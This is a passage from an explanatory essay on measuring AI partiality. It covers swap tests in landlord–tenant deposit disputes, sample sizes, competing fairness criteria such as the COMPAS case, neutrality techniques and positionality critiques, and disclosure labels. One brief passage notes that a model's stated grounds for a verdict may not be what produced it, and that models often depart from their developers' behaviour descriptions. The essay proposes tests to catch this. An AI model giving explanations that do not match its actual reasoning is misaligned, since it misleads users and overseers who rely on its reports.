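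Giving the model both versions of each dispute can reduce the number, because the tester then compares every dispute with itself and its difficulty no longer adds noise. Only the pairs with different outcomes reveal a gap. Suppose the evidence wins the case for the landlord but not for the tenant in 10 percent of pairs, and for the tenant but not for the landlord in 5 percent. The gap is still five points, but outcomes differ in only 15 percent of pairs:

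> pairs ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 470

Pairing reduces the number of verdicts needed from 3,140 to 940. The size of the reduction depends on how closely the two verdicts in a pair are related. If they were unrelated, outcomes would differ in about half the pairs, and the formula would give about 1,570 pairs, or 3,140 verdicts again.

Finding no gap doesn't prove that none exists. With 1,570 independent cases per side and identical win rates, the true gap could still plausibly be as large as 3.5 percentage points in either direction. Anyone who wants to certify a model as impartial should therefore set the largest tolerable gap in advance, then show that the whole plausible range falls within that limit. Few AI researchers do this. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16 percent of benchmarks came with any uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

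### When unequal outcomes are fair

A model can be impartial even if one side wins more often. Suppose a model decides 100 real deposit disputes and landlords win 65 of them. The reason might only be that landlords keep better records. If just one party had a receipt in each dispute, and it was the landlord in 65 of them, a model that always sided with the party who had the receipt would produce exactly this result. To reach 50 wins each, it would have to rule against 15 landlords who had receipts in favour of tenants who had none, so equal outcomes can be a sign of partiality. A swap test avoids this problem because both parties hold the same evidence in turn.

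Messick makes a similar distinction in educational testing. A group may score lower because the test is faulty, as when a science exam demands too much reading, or because its members have had less chance to learn the material. He regards the first as a measurement problem and the second as a social policy problem. If tenants lose because nobody told them to keep receipts, better advice for tenants would help more than a different model.

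The measure of merit may itself be unfair, though. Jacobs and Wallach describe American programs that identified the patients who most needed extra care by predicting what their care would cost. Black patients tended to cost less than equally ill white patients because they had less access to care. Only 18 percent of the patients one program selected were Black, yet its defenders could have said that it ranked everyone by the same rule. Receipts might also be an unfair measure if tenants usually clean their flats themselves.

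Unequal cases also require a choice between two kinds of fairness. Suppose landlords and tenants each make 100 factual claims, and 60 of the landlords' claims and 40 of the tenants' are true. A model accepts 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, regardless of who makes them.

| | Landlords | Tenants |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 |
| False claims accepted | 8 of 40 | 12 of 60 |
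| Share of accepted claims that are true | 48 of 56 (86%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |

The model makes mistakes at the same rate for both groups, yet its acceptance of a claim is less reliable when the claim comes from a tenant. Raising the tenants' figure to 86 percent would require different error rates for the two groups. The same conflict arose over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely American defendants are to reoffend. Its critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. When the groups' rates of reoffending differ, no imperfect program can meet both standards. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the dispute was about values, and that the mathematics obscured this from the people most affected.

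### Is neutrality impossible?

If no system can be neutral, a test of neutrality might seem pointless. Fisher and colleagues give three philosophical reasons to think that none can:

- Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some viewpoints reject.
- The political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are political positions too.
- Doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger.

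They add a technical reason, that people with opinions write the training data and rate the answers.

These are good arguments against claims that a model is neutral towards every viewpoint in every respect. They are much weaker against a claim that it is impartial between specified groups in a specified respect. For example, a model can require the same proof from landlords and tenants even if the rule about proof rests on a contestable idea of fairness. The technical argument shows that partiality is likely, which is a reason to test for it.

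Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it.

| Technique | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | Users get no help |
| Avoidance | Giving related facts without answering | Can confuse users or hint at an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Someone has to decide what is reasonable; risks false balance |
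| Output transparency | Labelling a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | Treating all users and similar topics alike | Ignores users' particular needs |
| Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own leaning | Reinforces what users already believe |
| System transparency | Documenting a model's general leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Offering many models with different leanings | Users may get contradictory answers |

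The techniques differ more than their shared label suggests. Uniform neutrality is closest to what a swap test measures. A system with reflective neutrality would fail a swap test of users' politics, because it is designed to give different people different answers. "Approximately neutral" therefore needs as much detail as "impartial", and a developer who uses the phrase should say which technique the model follows.

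### The view from somewhere

Murray-Rust and colleagues object to measuring bias in much of what language models do. The law can supply a standard for a program that decides who gets a loan, but when a model writes a story or discusses a strike, they argue, there is no decision to audit and no alternative output to compare. Calling its text "biased" then assumes that an unbiased text exists. They would rather ask about a model's *positionality*, the position from which it seems to speak.

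That position builds up from the texts a company collects, its training, its standing instructions, the application around the model and the conversation itself. People at each stage may produce something they didn't intend. For example, filters meant to keep harmful material out of one large collection of web text ended up removing text in African American English and text about LGBTQ people.

The critique is right that "less biased" has no meaning without a standard. General conversation does offer some things to compare, however, so the claim that it offers none is too strong. A researcher can ask for an account of a strike and then an account of a lockout with the same number of injuries, and compare who is blamed in each. No experiment can supply the one correct account of a strike. For open-ended writing, a list of omitted considerations and a statement of the writer's perspective are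 more useful than a neutrality score.

Murray-Rust and colleagues answer two objections to their proposal. The first is that applying positionality to corporate products could look like a misuse, because feminist scholars developed the idea partly to explain why people doubted the knowledge of marginalised groups. They reply that they are using it to ask why people trust models too much. The second objection is that a model isn't a person who can answer for its views. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept this, but they say people treat a model's text as if someone were speaking, and they think the companies and others who shaped it should be accountable.

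### Disclosing a judgment instead of looking neutral

If every answer reflects some standpoint, a model could disclose its judgment and the grounds for it instead of trying to look neutral. In the deposit dispute it might write: "This assessment counts only dated receipts. If a bank transfer to a cleaner also counted, the tenant would have the stronger case." The tenant then knows what decided the matter and what to argue about. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue more generally that people can contest a position once someone owns it, but not one presented as a view from nowhere.

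Disclosure can also describe a whole system. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label", modelled on food labels. It would list a model's leanings on economic and social questions separately, with likely sources such as its training data and the people who rated its answers. Because leanings vary by language and country, a model would need a separate label for each.

Disclosure has costs:

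- *Influence.* Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models still affected people's political decisions when those people knew about the bias.
- *Accuracy.* A label based on one set of prompts may be wrong for another, as the 300 versions of the political questionnaire suggest. Companies' descriptions of how a model should behave are no substitute, because models often depart from them.
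- *Sincerity.* A model's stated grounds may not be what produced the verdict.
- *Habit.* "This model can make mistakes" appears under every answer and says nothing about any of them. It could easily become another strategic ritual.

A tester can check by experiment whether a model's stated reason for a verdict is the real one. If the stated reason is the receipts, the tester can add a receipt for the tenant or remove the landlord's and see whether the verdict changes accordingly. If it doesn't, the disclosure is false. Disclosure is therefore a poor substitute for swap tests, but it gives them a specific claim to check. It works best for contestable judgments that readers can remake for themselves, and worst for a slant that the developer doesn't know about.

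### Choices that no test can settle

Experiments can show whether a verdict changed, whether a score varies with tone and whether a sample is large enough, but not which groups deserve protection from partiality. A test that compares landlords with tenants won't detect partiality against people who are still looking for a flat, and leaving them out is a decision about whose interests matter.

The swap test also depends on a value choice, because someone has to decide which facts are relevant. A legal formalist and a legal realist could agree on how much a sympathetic defendant changed a model's ruling and still disagree about whether the model passed.

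Choosing questions with known answers raises a similar difficulty when the questions are moral. Fisher and colleagues wrote questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and decided that a model should answer them directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, presented several viewpoints on 68.8 percent of them and avoided another 16.7 percent. Presenting several viewpoints is false balance if basic rights are settled, and appropriate pluralism if they are open to debate. More data about the model wouldn't help decide which it is.

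Someone has to weight the considerations on the list, and a person who cares most about newcomers will weight them differently from one who cares most about existing tenants. If a panel of graders with differing views is used, someone has to decide which views to include. The tolerable gap is also a value choice, since five points may be acceptable in a chatbot that recommends films but not in one that advises a court.

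Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue about such choices openly instead of hiding them in formulas. A tester could publish the score together with the individual results, the facts she treated as relevant, the weights she used and the largest gap she would accept. Someone who thinks newcomers should count for more could then recalculate the score with different weights and see whether the model still passes.
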